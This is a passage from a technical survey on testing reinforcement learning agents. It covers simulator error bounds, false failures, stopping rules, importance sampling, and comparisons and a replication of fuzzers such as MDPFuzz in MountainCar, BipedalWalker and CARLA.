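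The bound also uses the largest error in any state, including states that the agent never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages the error over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator. With this version, a simulator with poor physics for icy roads can still give a good bound for an agent that only drives in summer. A fuzzer weakens this advantage because it deliberately takes the agent to unusual states, where developers have probably had little real data to check the simulator against.

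### The simulation lemma

The best-known result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds the difference in discounted reward instead of the difference in failures. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the two environments differ only in their transitions, the lemma gives

difference in total reward ≤ γd / (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr show that this is much too high when γ is close to 1. The usual proof adds a fresh error of d at every step, as if all the probability were still in the right place. After enough steps, it has counted more than 100 per cent of the probability as misplaced. Keeping track of the remaining overlap gives

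difference in total reward ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − d))

The table compares the two bounds for d = 0.001.

| γ | Largest possible total reward | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

In the last row, the original bound is ten times the largest reward that any agent could earn, so it rules nothing out. The newer bound is 91 per cent of that maximum, which is hardly more useful to a tester. Lobel and Parr also show that an agent trained to be optimal in the simulator falls short of the best policy in the real environment by at most twice their bound.

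### Why search finds the simulator's errors too

The bounds concern average results, but a fuzzer delivers a list of individual failures, and some of them would not happen in reality. Suppose a tester runs an agent from 10,000 random starts and it would really fail from 1 per cent of them, or 100. The simulator reproduces 90 per cent of these failures. It also shows a failure for 2 per cent of the 9,900 harmless starts. The tester now has 90 real failures and 198 false ones, so only about 31 per cent of the reported failures are real. In general,

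share that is real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the real failure rate, s the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, and f the share of harmless starts that fail in the simulator.

The share of reported failures that are real drops as the agent improves. If the agent really fails from only 0.1 per cent of starts, and the simulator stays the same, about 4 per cent of the reported failures are real. A simulator that was good enough to debug an early version of an agent may produce mostly false alarms for the finished version.

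Even so, a list of reported failures can save a lot of work when only 31 per cent of them are real. Researchers measure this share by repeating the reported cases on a physical system. A team that does the same needs about three runs to find each real failure, instead of 100. The ten real failures that the simulator missed are a bigger problem, because repeating the reported cases will never uncover them.

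These figures assume random starts, and a fuzzer that looks for extremes can find an even smaller share of real failures. Suppose that in one start two parked cars overlap by a millimetre, and the physics engine throws them into the agent's path. This causes a collision every time, while the agent's worst genuine weakness causes one in only 60% of runs. Uesato and colleagues show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that, for a tester who knows the probability of failure from each start, the fastest way to find a failure is to run the agent repeatedly from the start with the highest probability. In this simulator, that is the start with the overlapping cars, so none of the failures found would be real.

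A milder form of the problem affects any fuzzer that ranks starts by a score, such as low reward. A start's score in a simulator combines its real danger with the simulator's error, so the starts with the highest scores tend to have a lot of both. If the two are independent and follow bell-shaped curves of equal spread, half of the amount by which a score exceeds normal is error on average, so a start that appears four points more dangerous than normal is on average only two points more dangerous. If the errors vary more widely than the real danger, the scores at the top of the list will be mostly error.

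Uesato and colleagues draw a batch of starting conditions from the environment's normal distribution and run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. They sample first, rather than searching directly for the highest score, because their failure predictor can be wrong. Sampling also keeps the search away from configurations that hardly ever occur, where simulators are least reliable.

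A reference policy also removes some false failures. If the overlapping cars hit any vehicle in the street, the reference policy crashes too and the tester discards the case. The check does not help if only the tested agent triggers the simulator error. For example, tyre grip may be unrealistic above a certain speed, and the reference policy may never drive that fast.

### Finding failures and estimating failure rates

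One reproducible failure shows that an agent has a fault, however the tester found it. Estimating how often the agent will fail requires knowing how the tests relate to the situations that occur in use. The fastest search in the analysis by Uesato and colleagues repeatedly runs the agent from a single start, so it would give the failure rate for that start only. Real fuzzers also tend to find a narrow range of failures. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that failure searches may converge on one type of failure, and Kang and colleagues found that most of MDPFuzz's failures in CARLA were alike.

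The difference matters most when a test finds nothing. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer is part of a security certification for medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company told Böhme that the decision to stop was based mostly on experience.

For random tests, there is a simple answer. If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, the probability of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

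p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the upper limit of the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody suffered the side effect in question. In CARLA, random testing completed an average of 2,377 episodes in 12 hours. If none had failed, the limit would be 3 / 2,377, or about 0.13 per cent, which is one failure in roughly 800 episodes. (Kang and colleagues in fact counted an average of 157 distinct failures.)

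*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula for distance. To show at 95 per cent confidence that a car causes fewer than one dangerous event per 100 million miles, a manufacturer has to drive it about 300 million miles without one. A car whose true rate is ten times lower than the limit still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one dangerous event over that distance, and so of failing the test.

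The formula requires independent tests drawn from the operating distribution, so the CARLA figure would hold for Kang and colleagues' random configurations but not for real traffic. The formula also requires an agent that stays the same throughout and an oracle that detects every failure.

Guided search violates both requirements for the draws, because each test depends on earlier results and the tests don't follow the operating distribution. If a fuzzer runs 2,377 episodes without a failure but only moves one parked car by a few centimetres on an empty street, the result is little better evidence than one successful test. The same result at the hardest junctions in the city is more reassuring than 2,377 random drives without a failure, but the formula can't quantify how much more.

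The chance of a failure also changes during the search. Suppose the chance of a collision is one in a million per test until the fuzzer finds a starting state from which the car runs a red light, and one in twenty afterwards. A thousand tests without a collision before that discovery do not limit the risk after it. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied this effect in ordinary software in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who relies on them may stop testing when reaching the permitted risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

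Better estimators for guided fuzzing exist, but they don't estimate the risk of failure in ordinary use. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define residual risk as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug, which helps someone decide whether to keep the fuzzer running. A passenger wants to know the probability that the next journey ends in a crash. These probabilities can differ greatly because the fuzzer's next input is nothing like a typical journey.

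### Turning hard tests back into a failure rate

Testers can concentrate on difficult situations and still estimate the failure rate if they record how much more often they tested each situation than it occurs in use. This technique is known as importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of start x in operation and q(x) its probability in the test. With n tests, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

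Here cᵢ is 1 if test i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose fog occurs on 1 per cent of journeys, but a tester includes it in 500 of 1,000 tests. The agent fails 50 times in fog and once in clear weather, so the raw failure rate is 5.1 per cent. Each foggy failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and the clear-weather failure has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, which is more than the 50 foggy failures combined. The weighted estimate of the failure rate is (50 × 0.02 + 1.98) / 1,000, or about 0.3 per cent.

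The estimate is correct on average only if every situation in which the agent can fail in use has some chance of being included in the test. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states the same condition. If the tester had run all 1,000 tests in fog, the estimate would have been about 0.1 per cent, and the tester could not have told from the data that two thirds of the risk was missing.

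The tester also has to know the weights. For MDPFuzz, the tester could in principle calculate q(x) at each step from the selection probabilities and the size of the random changes. But the changes are small, so most situations have almost no chance of being the next test. An occasional failure in such a situation would receive an enormous weight and dominate the result.

According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the dimension of the problem, here the number of inputs, although a well-chosen q reduces it. Suppose the mismatch between p and q in each input multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1. The 63 inputs that Kang and colleagues vary in CARLA would then multiply it by about 400.

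Uesato and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties. They draw a start from the operating distribution, use their predictor to estimate the probability f that the agent will fail from it, and run the agent with probability √f. A start with a 4 per cent risk is therefore twice as likely to be run as one with a 1 per cent risk. To correct for this, they weight each failure by 1/√f, multiplied by the average of √f over all the starts drawn. The tester needs examples of real starts, such as a log of journeys, but no formula for p. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still correct on average, provided that f never gets too close to zero.

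Weighted testing can require far fewer episodes than random testing. The simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested falls about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 330,000 episodes without a fall to support a claim that the rate is no higher than that. However, the weights correct only for the choice of situations. If the tests run in a simulator, the result estimates how often the agent would fail in that simulator, even when the starting situations come from real traffic data, as in some accelerated driving tests.

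### Stopping rules, residual risk and simulator fidelity

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. Mileage-based testing accumulates ordinary driving, so it resembles random sampling from the operating distribution. In scenario-based testing, the tester divides driving into types of situation, such as merging or turning left, and deliberately tests each one. Companies prefer it because it takes far fewer miles.

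Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing has no sound rule for when to stop. Testers often stop when they have covered a certain share of the scenarios, but this share depends on how they divide up continuous quantities such as speed, and it does not translate into a probability of failure. Their alternative is to decide how much risk is acceptable and test until the estimated residual risk is below that level. They define the risk as the probability of failure in a randomly chosen operating scenario, which is the sum over all types of

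(failure rate within the type) × (how often the type occurs)

Scenario-based tests can supply the first factor, but the second has to come from real driving data, and it changes with new roads and roadworks.

They also question whether scenario-based testing does more to make cars safe. An old study of IBM software found that over 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. A method that finds many such faults may improve safety less than one that finds a few faults that often cause failures.

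To compare the methods, Zhao and colleagues assume that the car has a single fault, which engineers repair completely once a test reveals it. The table applies their model to invented numbers. A tester has 1,000 tests and 100 types of scenario, and scenario-based testing gives each type ten tests. The fault affects one type and causes a failure in 10 per cent of cases of that type.

| | Affected type is 0.1% of driving | Affected type is 20% of driving |
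|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before testing | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance that mileage-based testing finds the fault | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that scenario-based testing finds the fault | 65% | 65% |
| Expected failure rate afterwards, mileage-based | 0.009% | Almost 0% |
| Expected failure rate afterwards, scenario-based | 0.003% | 0.7% |

Scenario-based testing works better when the affected type makes up less than an equal share of driving, here 1 per cent, and mileage-based testing works better when it makes up more. In this example, the disadvantage of choosing the wrong method is much larger when the fault is common. The model doesn't account for severity, though, and a rare fault that kills people may matter more than a common one that scratches bumpers. A tester can reduce the disadvantage of scenario-based testing by running more tests on common types.

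Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator if its estimated failure rate is within a chosen tolerance of the rate on the road, with a chosen level of confidence. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The two rates must be within two percentage points of each other with 95 per cent confidence. The calculated confidence is 83 per cent, so the simulator fails the test. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios raises the confidence to 91 per cent, which is still too low. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9 per cent) and passes.

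The simulated and road estimates differ because of chance in each sample and bias in the simulator. Extra simulated runs reduce only the chance error in the simulated sample, so they help only up to a point. In the example, 50,000 further runs give a 95 per cent interval of 2.7 to 3.0 per cent for the simulator's failure rate, but the 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a road failure rate of about 1.8 to 5.0 per cent.

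Zhao and colleagues point out that a simulator can match the real failure rate without producing the same kinds of failure. A car might brake too late in 3 per cent of simulated scenarios and overlook cyclists in 3 per cent of real ones, and the simulator would still pass their test. They consider false failures in a simulator tolerable and missed hazards catastrophic, but their test treats overestimates and underestimates of the failure rate alike.

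The test is weakest for rare failures. If neither the 500 road scenarios nor the 2,000 simulated ones contain a crash, the two estimates agree at zero, yet the real crash rate could still be as high as 3 / 500, or 0.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models, but they leave how to combine it with the test results to future work.

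## Comparisons of fuzzers on toy tasks and in a driving simulator

A team choosing a fuzzer needs to know whether the best method on a small task is also the best on a large one, and most published evidence comes from small tasks.

Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026), in *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, reviewed 49 studies from 2013 to May 2025, more than half of them from 2023 and 2024. They write that researchers have not validated their testing frameworks in real-world applications, and that the reliance on simple tasks limits the evidence. Lin and colleagues used the review's counts to list every environment that more than two papers had used. Twelve papers used Cart Pole, 8 used MountainCar, 7 used Lunar Lander, 4 each used BipedalWalker and CARLA, and 3 each used four other games and grid worlds. CARLA is the only high-fidelity simulator on the list, and none of the nine environments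 is a physical system.

Cart Pole and MountainCar make up 20 of the 47 uses. *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on the software library that includes both, recommends such tasks for quick and simple evaluations of new algorithms and notes that their physics leaves out collisions and contact forces. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), a perfect score on Cart Pole does not show that an agent can learn complex tasks. The same caution seems reasonable for a fuzzer that does well on Cart Pole. Researchers still start with these tasks when they test new methods. In August 2026, for example, He and colleagues evaluated Delta on Cart Pole, MountainCar, another classic control task and two simulated walking robots.

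### Six methods in three environments

Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing on MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA. They gave every method 12 hours per run on the same hardware and repeated each run five times with different random seeds. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because a replication had found that simpler guidance often works better than the original mixture models.

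The counts of "unique" failures use a generous definition. Two failures are distinct if either the start or the sequence of states differs, so a car that hits the same wall from two slightly different positions counts twice. The counts include only failures that passed the check with the reference policy.

The table gives the average number of unique failures per run, with their share of all tests in brackets. The last column gives the standard deviation across the five CARLA runs, as a percentage of the average.

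| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Deviation in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) | 55% |
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) | 5% |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) | 68% |
| Diffusion generator | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) | 9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) | 67% |
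| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) | 42% |

MDPFuzz ranks first in all three environments. Random testing ranks second on the two smaller tasks but fourth in CARLA, where quality-diversity search and the diffusion generator rank above it. Otherwise the order changes little. The rank correlation between BipedalWalker and CARLA is 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 unrelated ones.

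Kang and colleagues attribute the decline of random testing to the size of the search space. On a small task, faulty states are easy to hit without guidance, so the fastest method does well, whereas dangerous configurations in CARLA are harder to find by chance. This explanation is plausible, but the three environments also differ enormously in how long a single test takes.

### What a test costs

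In 12 hours, random testing completed 626,885 tests on MountainCar (about 0.07 seconds each), 444,764 on BipedalWalker (about 0.10 seconds each) and 2,377 in CARLA (about 18 seconds each). One CARLA test therefore took as long as roughly 260 MountainCar tests.

Suppose an episode takes c seconds to run, the fuzzer spends another o seconds deciding what to try, and a share r of its tests fail. In a budget of T seconds it finds

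failures = T × r / (c + o)

Random testing has almost no overhead and a failure share of r₀. The fuzzer therefore finds more failures than random testing only if

r / r₀ > 1 + o / c

The diffusion generator completed 247,001 tests on MountainCar, which implies an overhead of about 0.11 seconds per test. To match random testing's total number of failures, it would have needed 2.5 times as many failures per test, but it had about half as many. With the same overhead in CARLA, it would need only 0.6 per cent more failures per test than random testing. It completed 2,380 tests there, three more than random testing, so its guidance added practically no time.

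The same calculation shows that MDPFuzz had only a small lead over random testing on MountainCar. It found 44 per cent more failures per test but ran 29 per cent fewer tests, so it found only 2 per cent more failures in total. That difference of 130 failures is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of random testing alone, which was about 155.

Random testing ranks second in total failures on MountainCar because it is fast; it ranks fifth of six in failures per test. The four fuzzers that mutate existing starts fail the agent in 1.20 to 1.31 per cent of tests on this task, but their total failures range from 1,045 to 5,861. Part of the difference arises because CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discarded so many starts that they had none left to mutate. Both stopped within four hours on MountainCar and within eight on BipedalWalker. In CARLA, however, they completed nearly as many tests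 as random testing.

On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in each of its five runs. The initial stock also held 1,000 starts, so the number of failures probably depends more on the rule for discarding starts than on how well the fuzzer finds failures.

If a BipedalWalker episode took 18 seconds, each method would complete about 2,400 tests in 12 hours. With the failure shares in the table, quality-diversity search would find about 133 failures, MDPFuzz 80 and random testing 43. The winner changes although the task and the agent are the same. (This assumes that the share of failing tests is the same early in a run as over the whole of it, which may not be true for methods that learn as they go.)

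However, adjusting for the resources each test uses doesn't fully predict the CARLA results. MDPFuzz did better than quality-diversity search there, rather than worse. The diffusion generator had fewer failures per test than random testing on both small tasks, but more in CARLA. The quality of the guidance also seems to depend on the environment, which a simple adjustment for resources can't capture.

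### How firm the CARLA ranking is

A serious weakness of the CARLA column is that the two leading methods' results varied widely from run to run. MDPFuzz averaged 291 failures with a standard deviation of about 160, and quality-diversity search averaged 195 with a standard deviation of about 133. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 93 failures, almost as large as the difference itself. Even MDPFuzz's lead over random testing is less than two standard errors.

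The diffusion generator, which placed third, provides the clearest evidence that guidance helps in CARLA. It found only 31 more failures than random testing, but the results of both methods varied little, so the difference is about 3.6 standard errors.

Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's overall lead is statistically significant under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They give one result per method, not one per environment. With five pairs of runs, the two-sided test cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, so it could not have found a significant difference in CARLA alone at their 0.05 level. The reported significance presumably comes from combining the environments. If they combined raw counts, BipedalWalker would have had the most influence, because the test gives more weight to larger differences and the differences there are in the thousands.

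If the averages and deviations in the table are about right, a tester would need around 37 runs of each of the two leading methods to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between them. At 12 hours each, the 74 runs for this one comparison would take more than a month of computing.

One possible reason for the variation is that each CARLA run began with only 100 starts. If a fuzzer happens to find a dangerous start early, it can generate many slightly different versions, and all of them count as unique failures under the definition used. A run that doesn't find one early ends with far fewer failures.

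### Variety of failures

Kang and colleagues also assessed how varied the failures were, using two measures from *The Pursuit of Diversity*. Both reduce the data to a few dimensions, group similar failures into clusters and count the clusters. One uses the starting configurations, and the other, shown in the table, uses what the agent did afterwards.

| Method | Behaviour clusters, BipedalWalker | Behaviour clusters, CARLA |
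|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| Random testing | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Diffusion generator | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 7.4 |

The three methods with the most varied failures on BipedalWalker have the least varied failures in CARLA. Some of the CARLA figures are noisy, with deviations of 58 to 71 per cent for three of the methods, so the exact order means little. But varied failures on BipedalWalker give no reason to expect that a fuzzer will find varied failures in CARLA. The MountainCar results don't help in choosing a fuzzer either, because every method scores 2.0 there. This way of choosing clusters can't return fewer than two, so a score of 2.0 may mean that the failures have no real groups.

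The clusters appear to correspond to different kinds of failure. In the BipedalWalker examples that Kang and colleagues examined, two falls from one cluster were forward, after unstable footing at low speed, and two from another were backward. However, variety in the starting conditions is a poor guide to variety in behaviour. The 97 failures that SeqDivFuzz found on BipedalWalker came from eight clusters of terrain on average, more than for any other method, but formed only two clusters of behaviour.

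The 291 failures that MDPFuzz found in CARLA may be less useful to a developer than the 157 from random testing, because they amount to about two kinds of behaviour, compared with about six for random testing.

Kang and colleagues recommend combining fuzzers because the methods rarely found failures from the same starting conditions. This is weak evidence for combining them, because two runs of the same fuzzer might also hardly overlap when the inputs are continuous. The differences in behaviour are a better reason.

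### Using the failures to repair and monitor the agent

Kang and colleagues tested two uses for the failures they found, retraining the agent and predicting failures before they happen, but only on BipedalWalker. They considered MountainCar so simple that the agent would overfit, and estimated that training in CARLA would take over a month. It is therefore unclear whether these results extend to a more realistic environment.

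For the repair, they mixed 10,000 steps from failed episodes with 90,000 normal steps from the agent's original training, gave the failure steps ten times the weight, and trained the agent further on the mixture. They then fuzzed the repaired agent for another 12 hours. The largest improvement came from training on failures found by quality-diversity search, which reduced the number of failures the same fuzzer could find from 2,418 to 1,414, or by 41.5 per cent.

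However, that agent's failure rate rose from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent on 1,000 random starts that Kang and colleagues had set aside. Their figures imply that the repair fixed 12 of the 16 original failures and caused 15 new ones. With so few failures, chance could explain the increase, but there is no sign that the agent became safer on ordinary starts.

Other fuzzers gave similar results. MDPFuzz found 31 per cent more failures in the agent repaired with quality-diversity failures than in the original, and random testing found 15 per cent more. In an agent trained on failures from CureFuzz, random testing found 48 per cent more. Training on one fuzzer's failures seems to have taught the agents to handle the cases that fuzzer tends to generate, at the expense of others.

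Only repair with the failures from SeqDivFuzz reduced the failure count for all six methods, by 2 to 80 per cent. SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest failures, so a good repair apparently does not need many failures.

All these percentages call for caution because the failure counts for the original agent differed between the two experiments, although both allowed 12 hours. Random testing found 4,399 failures in the repair experiment and an average of 8,026 in the main comparison, while quality-diversity search found 2,418 and 7,330. A threefold difference before any repair makes a reduction of 41.5 per cent harder to interpret. CureFuzz also found between 785 and 804 failures in every version of the agent, repaired or not, so its count barely responds to changes in the agent.

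To predict failures, Kang and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish the last 25 steps before a failure from 25 steps of a successful episode. Its accuracy was 93 to 100 per cent, even when the training and test failures came from different fuzzers. A network that always predicted success would have scored 70 per cent, because 30 per cent of the examples were failures.

Failures would be much rarer in use than in the experiment, where a typical false-positive rate was 0.24 per cent. Suppose a monitor with that rate checks each 300-step episode in 12 blocks of 25 steps, with independent errors. In 1,000 episodes, it would raise a false alarm in about 28, while the robot would fall in about 16. At the highest rate measured, 5.16 per cent, it would raise a false alarm in about 460. The examples also run up to the moment of failure, when the robot may already be toppling, so the accuracy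 does not show how early a warning could come.

### The replication of MDPFuzz

Two years before this comparison, Mazouni and Gotlieb reran the original MDPFuzz code, with and without corrections, and then reimplemented the method from its published description.

The code had several faults. In a task where agents cooperate to reach landmarks, the fuzzer was meant to store starting states, but the simulation altered the stored objects as it ran, so they ended up holding the final states of episodes. In the same task, the program calculated small changes for the sensitivity measure but never applied them. On BipedalWalker, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. The comparison version without novelty guidance was available only for BipedalWalker, and it still spent time calculating novelty before ignoring the result.

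With these faults corrected, the version without novelty guidance found more failures than full MDPFuzz on three of the four original tasks. On the fourth, CARLA, novelty guidance helped, as Pang and colleagues had reported. On the landmark task, the original finding reappeared only when at least one fault remained in the code, which suggests that the faults had affected the published results.

For the second study, Mazouni and Gotlieb added Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, for a total of seven tasks, and gave every method 5,000 tests instead of a fixed time. The simpler version again did at least as well on every task. It found 175 per cent more failures on the aircraft task ACAS Xu and 33 per cent more in CARLA this time. They also tried 20 combinations of settings for the mixture models, and none justified using them.

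The two CARLA results contradict each other, and the time spent calculating novelty does not explain why. It should give the simpler version an advantage under a time limit, but the simpler version lost under the time limit and won when both had the same number of tests. The studies used different code, and each ran CARLA only three times, in a simulator whose randomness nobody can fully control. The CARLA runs of Kang and colleagues varied so much that three runs are probably too few to say whether novelty guidance helps there.

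Neither study repeats the CARLA test in the later comparison. Mazouni and Gotlieb used the original setup, with 406 numbers in the input, whereas Kang and colleagues used 66 and a different driving agent, because the earlier agents were not available. Guided mutation did better than random testing in both setups. This agreement is stronger evidence for MDPFuzz in CARLA than either team's results alone, although both teams used the same simulator.

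Lunar Lander was the only one of the seven tasks on which neither fuzzer beat random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb did not explain why. They first suspected that the failures were spread evenly over the input space, which would give a search no guidance, but their map of four million starts had a dense region of failures in one corner.

Sample size may be part of the explanation. At a failure rate of about 0.5 per cent, 5,000 random tests would find about 25 failures, give or take five, so a fuzzer's modest advantage over random testing would be hard to detect. Low reward may also have been a poor guide to failures. Lin and colleagues mapped the reward of a different Lunar Lander agent and found that successful landings from the centre of the input space earned little reward, while the failures lay in a corner. A fuzzer that follows low reward would be drawn towards the centre and away from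 the failures. If Mazouni and Gotlieb's agent had a similar pattern, the guidance would have made failures harder to find.

### Counting tests until the first failure

Lin and colleagues compared most of the same methods differently, by counting how many tests each needed to find one failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. They chose agents that failed on fewer than 0.5 per cent of random starts.

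| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Diffusion generator | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

MDPFuzz ranks last on Cart Pole and first on MountainCar, so rankings can change greatly even between two toy tasks. The failures on MountainCar lie in a region of low reward, which guides MDPFuzz to them, whereas the rewards on Cart Pole are all equal and can't guide its search.

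Kang and colleagues found MDPFuzz 2 per cent ahead of random testing on MountainCar, but in Lin and colleagues' results on the same task it appears more than 20 times as efficient. The two studies used different agents and measures, and Lin and colleagues varied the car's velocity as well as its position. They also gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 random starts that the agent had already passed, and left these out of the test count. If these are counted, MDPFuzz needs about 2,096 tests, almost as many as random testing. At this agent's failure rate of 0.056 per cent, a tester drawing 2,000 random starts would have a 67 per cent chance of finding a failure before the fuzzing began.

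The comparison of MDPFuzz with Prior Random Testing depends heavily on how long each test takes. On MountainCar, Prior Random Testing needs more than four times as many tests as MDPFuzz but finishes in 2.2 seconds, compared with 4.7, because it does so little computing. If each test took 18 seconds, Prior Random Testing would need 2.2 hours, while MDPFuzz would need about half an hour, or ten and a half hours including its preparation.

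A fuzzer's own calculations can also be slow on high-dimensional tasks. On Humanoid, which has 47 inputs, MDPFuzz took about 553 seconds per test to calculate novelty. Preparing the 2,000 starts would have taken more than 12 days, so Lin and colleagues switched the novelty calculation off.

### The case for toy tasks

Despite these problems, some of the most informative results so far come from toy tasks, and the Lunar Lander map is the best example. Running its four million starts at CARLA's 18 seconds per test would take about 2.3 years. Without the map, Mazouni and Gotlieb could not have ruled out evenly spread failures, a natural explanation for the tie.

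A map of failures also shows which ones a fuzzer misses. When Lin and colleagues plotted the known failures of their Cart Pole agent, they saw that quality-diversity search had missed those where the cart starts at the far left with no velocity, although it found plenty elsewhere. They expect more tests would hardly help, because the method keeps returning to failures it has already found. In CARLA, nobody has a complete list of failures to compare with, so a fuzzer could miss a whole group of them without anyone noticing.

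Fast tests also make it possible to measure the role of chance properly. Lin and colleagues ran up to 100,000 random tests on each agent to establish its failure rate. Running 100,000 tests in CARLA would take three weeks per agent. A campaign of 2,377 tests takes 12 hours in CARLA but under three minutes on MountainCar. A researcher could repeat the MountainCar campaign 20 times in an hour, and could then judge much better whether a 50 per cent difference between two methods is real.

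Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the randomness in BipedalWalker and Lunar Lander so that the same start always led to the same episode, and Lin and colleagues did the same for all their tasks. With exact replay, if a start that used to fail now passes, the change must come from the agent or the code. This makes it much easier to debug a fuzzer, and the faults in the MDPFuzz code show that fuzzers need debugging. However, with a fixed seed, the ground in Lunar Lander never changes, so the tests don't show how the agent would do on other landscapes.

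These are good reasons to develop and debug fuzzers on toy tasks, but not to rank them there for use on systems that are slow to test. In the version of MountainCar that Kang and colleagues used, for example, only the car's position varies, and the whole valley is 1.8 units wide. Random testing tried more than 600,000 positions in each run, or about one every 0.000003 units. A sweep of 10,000 evenly spaced positions would take less than 12 minutes and find every failing stretch wider than about 0.0002 units. Since there is hardly anything left to search for, the number of failures found in 12 hours mostly measures how many tests a fuzzer can run per second.

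Lunar Lander is a better toy task for this purpose. Its input has two numbers, so a complete map is still feasible, but the failures are rare and clustered, and the reward may lead a fuzzer away from them. When a method fails there, researchers can find out why. Papers could also make toy results more useful by reporting failures per test and computing time per test separately, so that readers can work out what would happen if each test took 18 seconds or ten minutes.

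Even then, the change in ranking between MountainCar and CARLA would not show the effect of realism. Kang and colleagues changed the task, the agent, the number of inputs and the resources each test required together. The agent's failure rate also rose from 1.1 to 7.2 per cent, and the initial pool shrank from 10,000 starts to 100. Any of these changes could have moved random testing from second place to fourth, and separating their effects would take experiments that change one feature at a time.

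## Experiments that change one feature of the environment or swap the simulator

Researchers change a single feature of a task, or keep the scenario and replace only the simulator, to find out which feature of an environment affects a result. The best-known single-feature experiments date from 2018 to 2022, so their scores come from older learning algorithms. Researchers still use these designs, and in 2026 they applied them to buildings and computer networks.

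### Adding real-world difficulties to simple control tasks

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) listed difficulties that agents meet outside the laboratory. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) defined nine of them and ran experiments on eight. They used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. They trained agents with two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes on each task.

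| Difficulty | How the team simulated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few samples to learn from | Added up the reward lost before the agent reached its final level | DMPO lost more than D4PG on every task |
| Delays | Held back actions, observations or rewards for a number of steps | Late actions and observations hurt quickly; late rewards mattered little below 100 steps, except for the humanoid |
| Many observations and actions | Added meaningless random numbers to the observation | Little effect on final scores |
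| Safety limits | Counted violations of limits on, for example, joint speed | More violations as the limits tightened |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Added noise, froze or cut off sensors, changed body dimensions or friction | Large drops; some trained policies failed completely |
| Several goals at once | Mixed the task reward with points for respecting the limits | Too much weight on the limits quickly reduced task scores |
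| Fast decisions | Delayed each action or repeated it for several steps | Scores fell with more repetition; the four-legged robot coped best |
| Learning from logs only | Trained on stored episodes from mediocre policies | Fair results for the two-legged and four-legged robots, failure on the other two tasks |
| Explaining decisions | No experiment | None |

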